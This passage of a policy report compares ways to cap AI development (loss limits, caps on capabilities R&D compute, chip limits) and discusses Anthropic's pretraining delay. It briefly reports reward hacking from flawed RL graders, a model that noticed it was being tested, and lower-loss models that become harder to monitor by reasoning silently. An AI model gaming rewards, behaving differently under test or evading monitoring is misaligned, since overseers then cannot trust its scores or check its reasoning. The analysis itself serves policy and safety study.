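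- **It would push labs towards RL.** A lab could take a small, cheap pretrained model and train it much harder with RL, or add ordinary text prediction to the RL stage, where the limit would not count it.

Kaplan thinks the shift to RL would also be dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL tasks, and flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents of bad behaviour, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). If a grader rewards the wrong thing, more RL trains the model to pursue high scores by any means.

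Kaplan supports this with automated tests of misaligned behaviour in four recent Claude models, where lower scores are better. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Larger pretrained models seemed to learn good behaviour more reliably.

This is weak evidence against a loss limit. Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing it was being tested, which could have improved its score. The comparison is also between pretrained models of different sizes, while the objection is about labs replacing pretraining with more RL.

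However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. The two companies therefore disagree about which stage of training carries more risk, and the published data is not enough to settle the question.

A shared limit would also need a common scale. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models would seem closer to any shared limit based on loss per token.

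Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a lab that has to wait could use the time to find better ways to train, then make a larger jump when the limit rises. This concern applies to limits on run size as well. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add post-RL measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Moving compute out of research

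Limits on a training run's compute or on a model's loss do not restrict a lab's research. Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal would limit both research and training by moving chips from capabilities R&D to other uses, such as serving customers.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and who started the job.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and classifies each job as capabilities work or not. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities work.
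3. It publishes the percentages, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks them.

Larsen and Dean say this basic version would not work against a company determined to cheat. They think additional checks could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates compute, though without any cap.

In their example, capabilities work takes 66% of compute without the cap and 20% with it, a 3.3-fold cut. The 66% includes customer traffic that the company trains on. By Greenblatt's formula, the lab would then improve its methods at about 58% of its previous speed with the same staff. If AI systems running on the same chips did all the research, the speed would fall to 30%. The final training run would also have to shrink or take longer.

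The weakness of a percentage cap is that the compute it allows grows with the company. If the lab's total compute increases fourfold a year, 20% of the total will equal 66% of the original total after about ten months. Without the cap, research compute would have grown at the same rate from a higher level, so the lab stays about ten months behind where it would have been. To keep slowing research, the regulator would have to reduce the percentage every year or set an absolute limit on chip-hours.

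AI Futures Project's example is stricter, because its minimum shares for customers and safety research leave only 5% of the lab's compute for capabilities R&D. AI Futures Project assumes the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. Cutting the capabilities share from 66% to an effective 10% would set the lab back about 16 months at the same growth rate.

Some work would escape such a rule. A company could generate training data in advance, buy it from an outside firm, or learn from its customers' conversations, while appearing to use its chips for permitted purposes. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Human researchers could also keep making models cheaper to run.

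It also argues that a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, though the time would be more valuable once AI systems do most of the research. One alternative is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research, which would slow progress more at high levels of capability. Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version of this rule. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

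### Limiting total chips

A limit on total chips is the hardest for a lab to evade by relabelling its work, because it covers pretraining, RL, experiments and AI systems doing research. Inspectors only have to count hardware. However, the limit misses chips that a company rents or smuggles, and it barely affects collecting a teacher model's answers for distillation. It also weakens as methods improve. If better methods depend on experiments, it weakens more slowly than a limit on individual training runs, because it restricts experiments too.

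The main drawback of limiting the supply of compute is that it also takes chips away from customers. The lab decides what to give up, and a lab in a close race may cut service to customers before it cuts research. The government imposing the limit may not mind this if the lab is a foreign rival. If the limit applies to domestic companies, they lose revenue and everyone else has less access to AI. This is why AI Futures Project mentions supply limits only in passing and prefers to direct how companies use their compute.

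The proposals also differ in what happens when they end. When a limit on training runs or research ends, a lab still has all its chips and can return them to training at once. AI Futures Project worries that a large stock of such chips could build up during an international pause, and that progress would become very fast if the agreement collapsed. A limit on the supply of new chips leaves a smaller stock.

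The same stock of chips is an advantage for a country slowing down alone. AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. It could do so if American companies had moved their chips to other work, but not if they had never bought them.

### Whose compute to cap

A cap on the leading labs gives other labs time to catch up. AI Futures Project argues that a cap would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have weaker American models to distil from and fewer American methods to copy or steal. The group estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

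The lag formula roughly shows what that estimate assumes. With a sixfold gap in compute, and compute growing fourfold and efficiency sixfold a year, Chinese labs would reach the paused American frontier in about seven months. For this to take a year, the lack of new American models and methods would have to slow their efficiency growth from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year. That is a very large drop, though a smaller one would be enough if they also lost access to chips.

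The effect of a pause would probably start slowly, because Chinese labs could keep distilling from every American model already on sale. They would lack a better teacher model only as they approached the old frontier, and some would then continue with their own RL, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Still, the argument is right that racing has a drawback. If a lead depends partly on models that rivals can query or steal, some of the compute used to extend it also helps the rivals.

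Chip controls and a domestic slowdown can therefore support each other. If Chinese compute stopped growing and efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, closing a sixfold gap would take more than four years instead of one. Achieving both fully is unlikely, but the comparison shows that how long a unilateral slowdown can last depends heavily on the rival's supply of chips.

Amodei wants both policies. He thinks the leading labs should slow down, but that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing Amodei's essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

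Anthropic has taken a small step of this kind on its own. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Amodei calls this delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (essay passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

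At the ECI's long-run rate of about 14 points a year, the frontier advances 1.6 points in six weeks. The delay may set Anthropic back by less than that, because its chips remain free for RL and experiments during the delay. The delay is more useful for the security work. AI Futures Project argues that American labs cannot yet protect their models from a foreign government, so if they race ahead, China could get the most capable models soon after they are built. Slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead later.

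However, a delay by one company does not slow its American competitors. A rule covering all of them would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of delaying. Even then, AI Futures Project expects a slowdown limited to the United States to gain at most about a year, while an agreement with China could gain years or possibly decades.

### Matching the cap to the aim

| Aim | Best fit | What it needs to keep working |
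|---|---|---|
| Find the models that deserve scrutiny | A threshold for operations per run that triggers duties | Regular reductions, and capability tests for efficient models |
| Keep every country below a given capability | A low limit on operations per run | Monitoring of small clusters, and limits on research into better methods |
| Hold development at a level until safety work catches up | A limit on measured capability, with loss as an early warning | Tests of unreleased models after RL |
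| Slow leading labs while they go on serving customers | A cap on compute for capabilities R&D | Auditors inside the companies, and a share that falls as total compute grows |
| Keep a rival behind | A limit on total chips | Control of smuggling and rental, and safeguards against distillation and theft |
| Slow down alone but keep the option of speeding up | A cap on R&D compute that leaves the chips in place | Strong security, and a rival whose chip supply is also limited |
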